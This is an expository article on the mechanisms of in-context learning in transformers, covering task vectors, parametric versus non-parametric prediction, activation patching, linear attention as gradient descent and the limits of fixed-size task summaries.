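# How in-context learning works: fixed-capacity predictors and task representations

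## The question and the ideas needed to answer it

In-context learning is the ability of a language model to perform a task that it infers from examples in its prompt. The model's weights, the numbers that training adjusted, stay the same. *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors* (Hendel, Geva and Globerson, 2023) gives an example in which a model continues "Apple → Red, Lime → Green, Corn →" with "Yellow". Each finished pair is a demonstration, and "Corn" is the query, the input that needs an output. If the demonstrations had paired English words with French ones, the right continuation would have been "maïs", so the demonstrations must change what the model does with "Corn".

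There are two broad explanations of how in-context learning works. The model may compress the demonstrations into a representation of the task, roughly "give the colour", which sets the behaviour of a function it learned in training. Or the model may keep the demonstrations as they are and compare each new query with them. It may also do some of each.

### Inside a transformer

The language models at issue are transformers, a type of neural network that handles text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words). The network turns each token into a vector, and a stack of layers then updates these vectors. GPT-3 has 96 layers. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe the process in terms of a residual stream: every token position has one running vector, and each layer adds its output to that vector. For position $i$ and layer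 $l$,

$$x_i^{l} = x_i^{l-1} + a_i^{l} + m_i^{l}$$

Here $a_i^l$ is the summed output of the layer's attention heads, and $m_i^l$ is the output of a small feed-forward network, usually called an MLP. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into a score for every token in its vocabulary, then turns these scores into probabilities for the next token.

The MLP works on one position at a time, so only the attention heads can carry information from one position to another. Each head multiplies the residual stream at every position by three learned matrices, which yields a query vector $q$, a key vector $k$ and a value vector $v$. Its result at position $t$ is

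$$y_t = \frac{\sum_{j \le t} \exp(q_t^\top k_j / \sqrt{d_k})\, v_j}{\sum_{j \le t} \exp(q_t^\top k_j / \sqrt{d_k})}$$

where $d_k$ is the number of entries in a key vector. This is a weighted average of the value vectors, with the most weight on positions whose keys best match the query vector. (The word "query" has two meanings in this field. Every position has a query vector in every head, whereas the query of a prompt is the single new input, "Corn".) A further matrix then writes the average back into the residual stream.

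The sum runs over $j \le t$, so a head reads only from its own position and earlier ones (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024, *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*). The vectors at "Apple", "Red", "Lime" and "Green" therefore cannot depend on "Corn". The final arrow comes last, so the heads there can draw on both the demonstrations and the query in every layer. The architecture allows both explanations. A head could bring a summary of the task to the final arrow, or it could match "Corn" against the earlier inputs and bring back information about their outputs.

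The residual stream also has room to store a task code alongside other information. It has hundreds of dimensions in small models and up to tens of thousands in large ones, while Elhage and colleagues give 64 or 128 as typical for an attention head. Different components can therefore use different subspaces (sets of directions within the same vector).

### Parametric and non-parametric predictors

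The textbook *Machine Learning* calls a statistical model parametric if its number of parameters is fixed, and non-parametric if that number grows with the amount of training data. For in-context learning, the demonstrations serve as the training data. A parametric predictor reduces them to a fixed number of values and then uses only those values and the query, whereas a non-parametric predictor keeps the demonstrations and compares the query with them.

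Take the demonstrations (1, 2), (2, 4) and (3, 6) and the query 10. A simple parametric predictor fits a line through the origin, $y = wx$, by least squares:

$$w = \frac{\sum_i x_i y_i}{\sum_i x_i^2} = \frac{2 + 8 + 18}{1 + 4 + 9} = 2$$

It predicts 20, and it needs to store only two running sums, however many demonstrations there are. The simplest non-parametric predictor, the nearest neighbour, finds the demonstration whose input is closest to 10, which is (3, 6), and predicts 6. Averaging over several neighbours would not help, because no average of 2, 4 and 6 exceeds 6.

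The second example reverses the result. With (−1, 1), (1, 1), (−2, 2) and (2, 2), the upper sum is −1 + 1 − 4 + 4 = 0, so the best slope is 0 and the line misses all four points. More data of the same sort does not help, since each further pair (−*a*, *a*) and (*a*, *a*) adds $-a^2 + a^2 = 0$. The nearest neighbour is right at $x = 2$. A parametric predictor is only as good as the family of functions built into it, and no straight line fits these points. The small size of the summary is not the problem, since a predictor of the form $y = w|x|$ also stores one fitted coefficient, gets $w = 1$ from these demonstrations and fits them all. It would also predict 10 at $x = 10$, where the nearest neighbour still predicts 2.

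Attention looks much like the non-parametric kind. McDermott, Heath and Parhi (2026), in *Lifelong In-Context Learning with Transformers Requires Parametric Forms of Attention*, note that when query and key vectors have length one, the attention formula above is the same as Nadaraya–Watson regression, a classical method that averages known outputs with weights that shrink with distance. The store of keys and values grows with the context. If the weights sharpen until only the closest key counts, the method becomes nearest-neighbour regression. McDermott and colleagues contrast this with linear attention, a variant that keeps one matrix of fixed size and adds $v_t k_t^\top$ to it for each token.

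A transformer with ordinary attention need not be a non-parametric predictor of the task. Suppose earlier layers have placed $x_i y_i$ and $x_i^2$ in the value vectors, and all the keys match the query equally well. The head then outputs the averages of these two quantities, whose ratio is the fitted slope. The same attention formula can therefore serve either kind of predictor, depending on what the other layers feed into it. In the colour prompt, a rule that copied the output of the nearest demonstration could answer only "Red" or "Green", so the colour of corn has to come from the weights.

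### The formal question

Let $S$ stand for the demonstrations, $x$ for the query, and $T([S, x])$ for the output of the transformer on the two together. Hendel and colleagues put the question as whether

$$T([S, x]) = f(x; A(S))$$

In this factorisation, $A$ turns the demonstrations into a parameter $\theta = A(S)$ without using the query, and $f$ applies $\theta$ to the query without using the demonstrations again. In the first numerical example, $A$ is the least-squares formula and $f$ multiplies the query by the slope.

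The equation is trivially true unless the size of $A(S)$ is limited, because $A$ could return the demonstrations unchanged and $f$ could be the whole transformer. *Iterative Amortized Inference* (Mittal, Mahajan and colleagues, 2025) describes ordinary in-context learning this way, with the tokens as $\theta$. It adds that the split between the two functions is not unique, because $f$ can absorb any computation that $A$ performs. $A$ cannot absorb everything $f$ does, because it has no access to the query $x$. By the paper's convention, all computation that does not depend on the query belongs to $A$. The claim to test is then that $A(S)$ fits into a fixed number of values, however many demonstrations there are.

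Two places in a transformer each meet half of this requirement automatically. The activations at the demonstration positions do not depend on the query, but their number grows with each demonstration. The vector at the final arrow has a fixed size but can depend on the query, "Corn". Researchers have to find a vector that has a fixed size and does not depend on the query.

A trained transformer is always one fixed function of its whole prompt, whether it fits slopes or predicts from neighbouring examples, so it can be a fixed function and still learn from its context. Parametric and non-parametric prediction differ in how this function uses $S$. Explanations based on task representations are compatible with those based on fixed-capacity functions, because a task representation can be the parameter $\theta$ of such a function.

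Three separate questions remain: whether the computation passes through a compact summary at all, how large that summary is, and whether it selects an old task or builds a new one. Almost any combination of answers is possible. A model that fits a slope of 2.37, which never appeared in its training, has learned a new task through a summary of one number. A model that picks among 18 stored tasks (the number Hendel and colleagues tested) could record its choice in five bits. A small summary is therefore not evidence, on its own, that the model is only selecting a stored task.

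### Retrieving a task or learning one

Task retrieval means using the demonstrations to select a task that the model already learned in training, and task learning means using them to work out a new one. *Dual Operating Modes of In-Context Learning* (2024) uses these terms and treats retrieval as statistical inference. If the demonstrations closely match a task from training, the model can assign that task a higher probability and answer without acquiring a new skill. Demonstrations can also fit more than one task. For example, the single demonstration (2, 4) fits doubling, squaring and adding two. *Beyond Prediction* (2026) therefore checks whether its demonstrations pick out one target concept before it scores a model on recovering the parts of that concept.

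Pan, Gao and colleagues (2023) devised the best-known test of the difference in *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context*. They ran GPT-3, LLaMA and OPT models on 16 text-classification datasets and altered the labels in the demonstrations. In one condition the labels were random, so a film review might carry the wrong sentiment. The prompt still showed that the task was sentiment classification, but the pairing of texts with labels was uninformative. In another condition arbitrary symbols such as numbers replaced the label words, so the models could infer the task only from the pairing.

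With random labels, accuracy stayed well above chance but hardly rose with model size or the number of demonstrations. Even the smallest GPT-3 model, with 350 million parameters, beat the chance baseline by around 10 points when given eight demonstrations. With arbitrary symbols as labels, small models gained little from extra demonstrations, while large ones improved steadily. At 16 demonstrations, the largest GPT-3 and OPT models in the study were as accurate with the symbols as with the true labels. This is fair evidence that the models have two abilities that respond differently to data.

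However, the dividing line is less sharp than the experiment makes it look. Pan and colleagues define "task recognition" as prediction that ignores how inputs are paired with outputs, which is narrower than retrieval. If the inputs are 1 and 2 and the outputs are also 1 and 2, only the pairing determines whether the rule is to copy the input or to swap the two numbers, yet the model may have learned both rules in training. Random labels would hide this kind of retrieval. Conversely, Pan and colleagues concede that a model might handle arbitrary symbols by mapping them back onto concepts from training, which would be an advanced form of recognition.

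Yang, Cho and Inoue (2025), in *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning*, looked for the two abilities inside models such as Llama3-8B. One group of attention heads moves the residual stream towards the subspace of the possible labels. A largely different group turns it towards the correct label within that subspace. Heads in the second group attend more to the query's tokens, which Yang and colleagues take as a hint that these heads match the query's meaning to the labels in context. If so, the two explanations of in-context learning may describe different parts of the same computation, at least in classification.

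### Testing the factorisation by patching

Evidence about the factorisation comes mostly from patching, the replacement of an activation in one run of a model with the activation from another run. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, set out the procedure with two prompts, "The Louvre is in" and "The Colosseum is in". The experimenter runs the model on the first prompt and saves its activations, then runs it on the second and overwrites one chosen activation with the saved one. If the answer moves from "Rome" towards "Paris", the activation carries information about the landmark. In a subspace patch the experimenter replaces only part of the vector:

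$$\tilde h = h - Ph + Ph'$$

where $h$ is the original activation, $h'$ the saved one, and $P$ the projection onto the chosen directions.

To study in-context learning, one saves a vector from a prompt with demonstrations and inserts it into a prompt without them. If the vector contains a compact summary of the task, the model should perform the task on queries that weren't used to produce the vector. Hendel and colleagues ran this test on language models, using a dummy query in the first prompt so that the saved vector could not depend on the real one. If the model instead compares the query with the demonstrations, no single vector should be enough, because the comparison requires the demonstrations. Subspace patches can test the size of the summary, since the task should transfer only if the patch covers enough directions. To distinguish retrieval from learning, one would insert vectors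 for tasks absent from training, or for settings between two familiar ones, and check whether the model performs those tasks or falls back on one from training.

A successful insertion shows that a vector is sufficient to produce the behaviour, but not that it is necessary. To test necessity, the experimenter puts a wrong activation into a working prompt and sees whether the behaviour breaks. Heimersheim and Nanda stress that the two tests can disagree. If a model had both a compact summary and a comparison route, and either was enough, restoring the summary would bring the task back, but damaging only the summary would do no visible harm. Some models also have backup heads that take over when an experimenter disables the usual ones. In one study cited by Heimersheim and Nanda, the backup compensated for about 70 per cent of the lost effect. Every patching result applies only to the kinds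 of prompt in the experiment.

A patch can also give the right answer for the wrong reason. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) reports that common interventions often push activations outside the range that natural inputs produce. In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) planted hidden pathways in four language models to test how much harm this can do. The pathways stayed inactive on every benchmark prompt, so anything they contributed after a patch could not be part of how the model normally works. On a task about gendered pronouns, two common measures of how far a patched activation lay from natural ones did worse than chance at identifying which successful patches worked through a planted pathway.

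The problem was rare in unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, where at most 0.8 per cent of successful interventions relied on individual units outside their natural range. In Qwen2.5-7B the share was about 30 per cent for one restricted type of patch on a grammar task. The experimenters had used an optimiser to search for that patch, and Liu and Chen found that optimisation tends to find patches that use hidden pathways. Patches whose directions come from a search are therefore more suspect than a vector copied directly from one prompt to another.

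### Added demonstrations and unfamiliar queries

The two kinds of predictor also respond differently to more data. A parametric predictor with a suitable family of functions improves quickly and then has little left to gain. With an unsuitable family, its error eventually stops falling, however many demonstrations it is given, as with the slope of 0. A good non-parametric predictor keeps improving, though sometimes very slowly. *Efficient and Minimax Optimal In-context Nonparametric Regression with Transformers* (Ching, Popescu and colleagues, 2026) proves that a trained transformer can reach the best possible rate for smooth functions, with a mean squared error of order $n^{-2\alpha/(2\alpha+d)}$ for $n$ demonstrations, inputs of dimension $d$ and smoothness $\alpha$. For $\alpha = 2$, halving the error takes about 2.4 times as many demonstrations with one input dimension and about 11 times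 as many with ten. Improvement is slower in high dimensions because even neighbouring points are far apart. If points are spread evenly in ten dimensions, a cube containing a tenth of them must span about 80 per cent of the range in each dimension.

The effect of a summary's size should be clearest on tasks with no pattern to exploit, such as recalling arbitrary numbers paired with invented names. McDermott and colleagues point out that the matrix in linear attention can hold only as many orthogonal key-value pairs as its rank. Any compact summary should likewise start to lose entries as the list grows, while a model that keeps and searches the demonstrations should not. Retrieval should produce an early plateau, since further examples add nothing once the task is clear, whereas learning should produce continued gains. A plateau alone would not show that retrieval is the right explanation,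 because an unsuitable family of functions or a full summary would also produce one.

In *Does learning the right latent variables necessarily improve in-context learning?*, Mittal, Elmoznino and colleagues (2024) found that models forced to summarise the demonstrations through a bottleneck did not generally do better on unfamiliar queries than models that could compare the query with the demonstrations directly. They had expected unfamiliar queries to show a clear difference, because far from the demonstrations a fitted line continues, while a nearest neighbour method repeats the closest value it has. They predicted that summarising would work better when a few numbers describe the task exactly, as the weights of a linear rule do. They predicted that direct comparison would work better for data from a Gaussian process, a random smooth function that no finite list of numbers can describe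 exactly.

Either of the factorisation's two components can fail. $A$ may extract the right slope while $f$, which the model learned from a limited range of inputs, gives a poor answer to a query of 10. Poor answers outside the training range therefore do not rule out a compact summary. Testing a model on unfamiliar tasks is different from testing it on unfamiliar queries. A model that can only retrieve tasks it learned in training should handle any input those tasks covered, but it should fail on a new rule even when the inputs are familiar.

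## Mathematical results: what a fixed-size summary can hold

Comparing the query with every demonstration and applying a fixed-size summary can be one and the same computation. Take demonstrations whose inputs $x_i$ are vectors with $d$ entries, and predict the output for a query $x$ by

$$\hat y = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} y_i\,(x_i^\top x)$$

The dot product $x_i^\top x$ measures how well a demonstration's input matches the query, and the rule adds up the outputs in proportion to these scores. This is linear attention, with inputs as keys and outputs as values. In this form it is a non-parametric predictor, because it goes back to all $n$ demonstrations for every query. But the query is a common factor, and taking it out of the sum gives

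$$\hat y = Wx, \qquad W = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} y_i x_i^\top$$

The matrix $W$ has $d$ columns and one row for each entry of the output. A new demonstration changes the entries of $W$ but not its size, and $W$ does not depend on the query. The rule therefore has the form $f(x; A(S))$, where $A$ computes $W$ and $f$ multiplies it by the query.

Suppose the input (1, 0) has output 3, the input (0, 1) has output 5, and the query is (2, 1). The query's dot products with the two inputs are 2 and 1, so the comparison gives (3 × 2 + 5 × 1)/2 = 5.5. The summary is $W$ = (1.5, 2.5), and multiplying it by the query also gives 3 + 2.5 = 5.5.

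These two descriptions differ in what the model stores. A transformer that applies linear attention to its stored keys and values never forms $W$, while a recurrent version of the same layer stores $W$ and discards the demonstrations. No experiment on inputs and outputs can distinguish the two, so only a test on the internal activations could show which one a given model does.

The same algebra works for curved functions if the model first converts each input into a list of features $\phi(x)$, such as squares and products of its entries. The summary is then $\frac{1}{n}\sum_i y_i\,\phi(x_i)^\top$, and its size depends only on the number of features. According to *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (Dong, Jiang and colleagues, 2025), the theoretically best single attention layer for random linear regression with Gaussian inputs has this form.

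### The gradient-descent account

Linear attention also matches a step of ordinary training. To fit a linear rule by gradient descent, one starts with some $W$, measures the squared error on the demonstrations, and moves $W$ in the direction that lowers the error fastest:

$$L(W) = \frac{1}{2n}\sum_i \lVert y_i - Wx_i\rVert^2, \qquad -\nabla L(W) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i (y_i - Wx_i)\,x_i^\top$$

At $W = 0$ the second expression becomes $\frac{1}{n}\sum_i y_i x_i^\top$, which is the summary matrix above. One gradient step of size 1 from zero therefore makes the same prediction as one layer of linear attention.

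The gradient step that a transformer implements can start from an initial guess $\omega_0$ other than zero. *Learning without training* (Dherin, Munn and colleagues, 2025) adapts a construction from von Oswald and others (2023). The value vectors carry the pairs $(x_i, y_i)$, and the layer after attention has the weights $(\omega_0, -1)$, which turn each pair into the initial guess's error, $\omega_0 x_i - y_i$. The layer's output then equals the prediction that $\omega_0$ gives after one gradient step on all the demonstrations. Dherin and colleagues call this an existence proof, since it shows that a transformer can implement gradient descent but not that training leads a language model to use it.

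One step is usually not enough. In the example above, the linear rule that fits both demonstrations is (3, 5), which predicts 11 for the query (2, 1) instead of 5.5. The exact least-squares solution needs a second matrix:

$$W = S H^{-1}, \qquad S = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i y_i x_i^\top, \qquad H = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i x_i x_i^\top$$

Zuo, Yin and colleagues (2025) point out in *Local Linear Attention* that plain linear attention treats $H$ as the identity matrix, which is a good approximation only when the inputs have unit variance and are uncorrelated. The MesaNet architecture keeps both $S$ and $H$ and computes the exact solution. Taking more gradient steps also approaches this solution. Each step is $W_{t+1} = W_t + \eta\,(S - W_t H)$, where $\eta$ is the step size. With $\eta = 1$, the prediction goes from 5.5 to 8.25 to 9.625, converging to 11.

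Dong and colleagues studied deeper linear transformers that represent the input and output of a demonstration as separate tokens. They found weight settings where the gradient of the training loss is zero. In these settings, the first layer joins each input to its output, and every later layer performs a step of a faster variant of gradient descent.

In ordinary gradient descent, the demonstrations affect $W$ only through $S$ and $H$. With 16 input dimensions and one output, $S$ holds 16 distinct numbers and $H$ holds 136, so 152 numbers are enough for any number of demonstrations and steps. But the same prediction can always be written as a weighted sum of dot products with the demonstrations. Evidence that a transformer performs gradient descent on a linear rule is therefore not evidence for or against a compact summary.

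### What softmax attention changes

Ordinary attention uses the exponential of the dot product, so the query no longer factors out. With one input dimension, a demonstration at $x_i$ contributes a curve $e^{x_i x}$ to the prediction as the query $x$ varies. No such curve is a weighted sum of the curves for other values of $x_i$. Each demonstration with a new input therefore adds a curve that the earlier ones can't combine to produce, and no finite set of features reproduces the exponential exactly. Softmax attention is still a non-parametric method without the division by the summed weights. *Test-time regression* (2025) derives that version from kernel regression, which predicts from similarities to stored examples.

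An approximate summary is still possible. The exponential of a score $s$ is the sum $1 + s + s^2/2 + s^3/6 + \dots$, and if one cuts the sum off at degree $p$, what remains is a polynomial in the entries of the two vectors. The number of features is the number of products of up to $p$ entries,

$$\binom{d+p}{p}$$

which is 66 for $d = 10$ and $p = 2$, and 1,001 for $p = 4$. How good the approximation is depends on how large the scores are.

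| Highest degree | Features for d = 10 | Features for d = 64 | Share of $e^s$ at s = 1 | Share of $e^s$ at s = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 66 | 2,145 | 92% | 12% |
| 4 | 1,001 | 814,385 | 99.6% | 44% |
| 10 | 184,756 | about 718 billion | over 99.99% | 99% |

A head with small scores spreads its attention widely, and a few features can approximate it. A head that picks out one demonstration among many has large scores, and approximating it with polynomials would take far more features than a model could store. The figures for $d = 64$ assume that the keys vary in all 64 directions. If a model's keys for a given task vary in only a few directions, the relevant $d$ is smaller. Whether softmax attention acts like a small summary therefore depends on the keys and scores that training produces.

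### Linear rules and smooth functions

The same division runs through the tasks themselves. For a linear rule with random weights and Gaussian noise, $S$ and $H$ contain everything that the best possible predictor needs from the demonstrations (given the noise level and their number). For a Gaussian process, the best prediction is

$$\hat y = \sum_i a_i\,\kappa(x_i, x), \qquad a = (K + \sigma^2 I)^{-1} y$$

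where $\kappa$ is the similarity function that defines the process, $K$ is the table of similarities among the demonstrations, and $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the noise. If $\kappa$ is the plain dot product, the sum collapses to $Wx$ and the process is linear regression under another name. If $\kappa$ falls off as a bell curve with distance, nothing collapses, and the predictor needs one coefficient and one stored input per demonstration. McDermott and colleagues write down a form of attention that computes this kind of prediction, but the matrix inverse makes it more expensive than softmax attention.

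In practice, finitely many numbers are enough to approximate a smooth function. If a function of one variable changes little over distances shorter than a tenth of the input range, about ten values describe it well. In ten dimensions the same reasoning gives $10^{10}$ values, so a fixed-size summary of a general smooth function is realistic only when the inputs have few dimensions or the function has a simpler structure.

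Zuo and colleagues prove that when a function is not linear, the average squared error of any linear fit stays above some positive constant. Under mild conditions, the local averaging that softmax attention performs has an error of order $n^{-3/(d+3)}$, where $n$ is the number of demonstrations and $d$ is the number of input dimensions. This error goes to zero as $n$ grows, but slowly. Local averages are biased near the edge of the data, where all the neighbours lie on one side. Fitting a linear function around each query corrects this bias and achieves $n^{-4/(d+4)}$, the optimal rate for smoothness 2. With ten input dimensions, halving the error takes about 20 times as many demonstrations for local averages, compared with about 11 times as many at the optimal rate.

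When the family of functions is right, a parametric predictor does much better. *A Theoretical Interpretation of In-Context Learning via Probabilistic Modeling* (Liu, Tang and Huang, 2026) assumes that pretraining has fixed a family of answer distributions with $K$ unknown parameters, and that the model estimates these from $n$ demonstrations by maximum likelihood. The excess error then falls as $1/n$, so halving it takes twice as many demonstrations, whatever the dimension of the input. For a standard class of distributions, the excess error is about $K/2n$ if the demonstrations are, on average, as informative about the parameters as the query is sensitive to them. Because the paper assumes the parametric form, this result is not evidence that language models are parametric predictors.

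### Transformers at the optimal non-parametric rate

Ching and colleagues constructed a network to prove that trained transformers can learn smooth functions at the best possible rate. Its first three blocks subtract the query from every demonstration's input and compute weights that fall to zero with distance. The next blocks build polynomials from these differences. The last blocks use gradient descent to fit a weighted polynomial around the query, and its constant term is the prediction. For ten input dimensions and smoothness 2, the polynomial has 66 coefficients, so the network does produce a short list of fitted numbers. But these numbers are not a task representation in the sense of $A(S)$, because the network fits them again for each query and they describe the function only near that query.

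The theorem has several assumptions:

- The inputs fill a unit cube with no empty regions, and the noise is bounded.
- The functions in training come from the same distribution as those in the test.
- The number of training sequences is at least of order $n^{2\alpha/(2\alpha+d)}\log^3 n$, where $\alpha$ is the smoothness.
- Training finds a network whose error on the training data is close to the lowest possible, which gradient-based training does not guarantee.

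The number of layers also grows with $\log n$, so the result concerns a series of networks, each trained for its own context length, rather than one network that improves as its prompt gets longer. The construction also lets the demonstration positions read the query. A language model that reads from left to right cannot do this when the query comes last, so the proof does not directly apply to it. As a check, Ching and colleagues trained a 12-block transformer on random functions of three variables and gave it between 15 and 35 demonstrations. As the number of demonstrations grew, its error fell in much the same way as the error of a classical local cubic fit, and it was lower throughout.

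A predictor can reach an optimal non-parametric rate without a non-parametric mechanism. Kim, Nakamaki and Suzuki had come close to the same rate in 2024 with a network that feeds features of each input into a single layer of linear attention. The features approximate a fixed set of wavelets (short, localised waves), and the attention layer estimates a coefficient for each. By the identity at the start of this section, those coefficients form a summary that does not depend on the query. The network's size has to grow as $n^{d/(2\alpha+d)}$ to reach the rate. For $\alpha = 2$ and 1,000 demonstrations, this is about 4 in one dimension and about 139 in ten, ignoring constant factors. A summary of limited size can therefore do as well as direct comparison at any given prompt length, provided that its designer can choose the size to suit that length.

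Liu, Tan and colleagues (2025) show a similar result for classification in *In-Context Learning as Nonparametric Conditional Probability Estimation*. Transformers estimate the probabilities of the possible labels at the optimal rate, up to logarithmic factors, as the number of training tasks grows and the number of demonstrations stays fixed. The theorem is about how well a model learns to predict from prompts of one length, and it does not imply that longer prompts help. Plain feed-forward networks that take the whole prompt as one input reach the same rate, so this optimality does not depend on attention.

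### Counting bits

For tasks without any pattern, a simple count shows how much a summary has to hold. Suppose a prompt pairs 1,000 known words with labels drawn at random from 1,000 possibilities. There are $1000^{1000}$ such lists. If the model answers only from the summary and the query, two lists with the same summary get the same answers, so the summary needs a different value for every list. That takes

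$$1000 \times \log_2 1000 \approx 9{,}966 \text{ bits}$$

A vector with 64 dimensions and 8 usable bits per dimension holds 512 bits, enough for 51 of the labels. The 8 bits are an assumption, since nobody knows how precisely a model can write and read its own activations. Doubling them would only raise the number of labels to 102, so a model that answers all 1,000 words correctly must be using more than this one vector.

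The count rules out a narrow channel, but not every compact summary. A residual stream with 4,096 dimensions would hold 32,768 bits under the same assumption, over three times what the list needs. A 64 × 64 matrix $W$ also has 4,096 entries. However, the model must also retrieve the information. Zuo and colleagues split the error of linear attention on such lists into two parts. One is interference, which occurs because every other stored pair adds a little of its own value when the model looks up a key. If keys and values are random vectors of length one, 999 other pairs in 64 dimensions produce an unwanted vector about $\sqrt{999/64} \approx 4$ times as long as the correct value. Linear attention would therefore fail on most of the list even though the matrix has enough entries to store it.

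Regular tasks need far less because the model's weights already contain most of the answer. If a prompt gives the French translations of 1,000 English words, a model that knows French only needs to store that the task is translation into French. Selecting one task from a million stored ones takes 20 bits. A linear rule with 16 weights, each stored to 8 bits, takes 128 bits and gives an answer for every possible input. In both cases, the required size depends on how many tasks the model must distinguish, not on the length of the prompt.

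Keeping a summary can even be safer than keeping a selection of the demonstrations. McDermott and colleagues give the example of a program that sets $x$ to 5, then $y$ to $x + 5$, then $x$ to 3, and finally $z$ to $y + x$. The answer, 13, depends on every line, so a model that drops any of them will fail. A model that just tracks each variable's current value needs to remember only two numbers before the last line, even in a much longer program with the same variables.

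### The claim that learning stops after d demonstrations

Dutta, Ansari and Das (2025), in *Assessing the Limits of In-Context Learning beyond Functions using Partially Ordered Relation*, propose a much tighter limit. They replace softmax attention with linear attention, which splits the output into a part that comes from the query's own tokens and a part $\Delta W q$ that comes from the demonstrations, where $q$ is the query vector and

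$$\Delta W = \sum_{i=1}^{k} (W_V x_i)(W_K x_i)^\top$$

Here $x_i$ is the embedding of a demonstration, and $W_V$ and $W_K$ are the matrices that produce values and keys. Each term in the sum has rank one, so with $k$ demonstrations and $d$-dimensional embeddings, the sum has rank at most $\min(k, d)$. The argument is correct up to this point for linear attention. Dutta and colleagues then conclude that once $k$ exceeds $d$, further demonstrations add no new information.

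The conclusion does not follow, because rank counts the independent directions of a matrix and does not limit how its entries can change. For example, when $d = 1$ the matrix is a single number, and its rank reaches the maximum of one after the first demonstration. But if the outputs are noisy, the estimate of the slope keeps improving with every further demonstration.

Any embedding after the first $d$ is a combination of those $d$, but the proof is wrong to conclude that its rank-one term is therefore a combination of theirs. For example, multiplying each of the vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1) by its own transpose gives a matrix with non-zero entries only on the diagonal, and the same is true of every weighted sum of the two matrices. The vector (1, 1) is the sum of the two vectors, but its product with its own transpose also has ones off the diagonal, so a third demonstration with this embedding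 adds a term that the first two cannot produce.

Dutta and colleagues also tested the claim on a small transformer they had trained on linear functions with 16 weights. Its error fell sharply up to 16 demonstrations and then levelled off, which they took as confirmation. But 16 noiseless examples determine 16 unknown weights, as long as no input is a linear combination of the others, so even an ideal predictor would show the same curve. If weights and inputs are standard normal, the ideal predictor's expected squared error after $k$ noiseless examples is $16 - k$, which falls linearly to zero at $k = 16$.

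The actual experiment included noise with a standard deviation of 0.05, so there was still a little to learn after the sixteenth example. With $k > 17$ examples, ordinary least squares has an expected excess error of $\sigma^2 d/(k - d - 1)$, which is about 0.013 at 20 examples and 0.003 at 32, compared with 16 at the start. Errors this small would not be visible on a graph of the whole curve.

The model's hidden vectors had 64 dimensions, so the stated bound would not reach its maximum until 64 demonstrations, but the test used at most 32. Each raw token holds only 17 numbers, which restricts the first layer, but later layers can spread the tokens over more directions. The error levelled off once there were as many demonstrations as unknowns in the task, as one would expect from any competent learner.

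A better test would separate the two numbers. One could keep 16 unknowns and change the model's width, or raise the noise to a standard deviation of 1. With that much noise, least squares would still have an excess error of about 1.07 at 32 demonstrations and 0.34 at 64, so a model that stopped learning at 16 would do visibly worse.

The same paper reports plateaus in language models that judged relations such as "less than" and "divides". Llama3's accuracy on "less than", for instance, stopped improving after about 115 demonstrations. The 8-billion-parameter version that Dutta and colleagues used has 4,096-dimensional embeddings, so $\min(k, d)$ cannot explain this plateau, even if one counts tokens instead of demonstrations.

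The rank bound matters when there are few demonstrations. With a single demonstration, linear attention's matrix has rank one, so it maps every query to a multiple of the same output. Dong and colleagues argue that an inserted task vector has the same limitation.

### Context as a change of weights

Dherin and colleagues start from the same idea, that the context acts like a change of weights, but their result is exact and holds for softmax attention. They look at an attention layer followed by an MLP whose first weight matrix is $W$. Let $a$ be the attention output at the query when the demonstrations are absent, and $a'$ the output when they are present. They ask how $W$ would have to change for the model to behave without the demonstrations as it does with them. The smallest change that works is

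$$\Delta W = \frac{W(a' - a)\,a^\top}{\lVert a\rVert^2}$$

Multiplying $\Delta W$ by $a$ gives $W(a' - a)$, because $a^\top a = \lVert a\rVert^2$. So $(W + \Delta W)\,a = Wa'$, and the rest of the network receives the same input as before. $\Delta W$ has rank one because it is the product of a column and a row, and $W + \Delta W$ gives the same output as $W$ for any vector perpendicular to $a$.

In a 10-layer transformer trained on linear regression, the outputs of the two computations agreed to about one part in a million. Innocenti and Achour (2025), in *A Simple Generalisation of the Implicit Dynamics of In-Context Learning*, extend the formula to every token position and to later blocks with standard layer normalisation, where the MLP's output bias changes along with $W$. *Equivalence of Context and Parameter Updates in Modern Transformer Blocks* (2025) gives a version for blocks like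 those in Google's Gemma models.

It would be natural to read the rank-one matrix as a compact task representation, but both $a$ and $a'$ depend on the query, and so does $\Delta W$. Suppose that $W$ is the identity matrix and that the demonstrations add (1, 1) to the attention output whatever the query is. For a query with $a$ = (1, 0), the formula gives

$$\Delta W = \begin{pmatrix}1 & 0\\ 1 & 0\end{pmatrix}$$

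For a query with $a$ = (0, 1), the rank-one formula gives the same matrix with its columns swapped. Neither matrix changes anything when applied to the other query. The demonstrations here have a compact, query-independent effect, the vector (1, 1), which the formula obscures. In other cases there may be no such effect, but the formula still gives a rank-one matrix for each query.

A rank-one matrix can turn any non-zero vector into any other, so the formula holds for untrained networks, for prompts that contain no task, and when a recurrent network replaces attention. The low rank is therefore not a discovery about how models store tasks. Dherin and colleagues acknowledge a similar limit to their second result, which presents the changes from successive tokens as steps of gradient descent. They note that any sequence of additive changes can be written this way, and that the interesting part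 is what the steps look like. In a transformer trained on linear regression, these implicit changes reduced the error much as explicit fine-tuning on the same examples did, and the two sets of weight changes pointed in similar directions. That suggests useful learning on this task, but the changes are still not a summary that could be computed before seeing the query.

With linear attention, such a summary does exist inside the formula. The change factors into

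$$\Delta W = W \Big(\sum_i v_i k_i^\top\Big) P_x$$

where only $P_x$ depends on the query. The middle factor is the matrix of summed key-value products that linear attention stores, and it can have any rank up to its size. For transformer blocks in general, Dherin and colleagues conclude that no single fixed weight change can represent the context exactly.

An approximate fixed matrix may still be good enough. Dherin and colleagues computed the exact changes for a set of calibration queries and then fitted one matrix to all of them by least squares. *Transmuting prompts into weights* (2025) similarly uses an average vector for the bias and a matrix that sums rank-one terms, so the matrix need not have rank one itself. Unlike the exact formula, such a matrix meets the requirements for $A(S)$ because its size is fixed and it stays the same for every new query.

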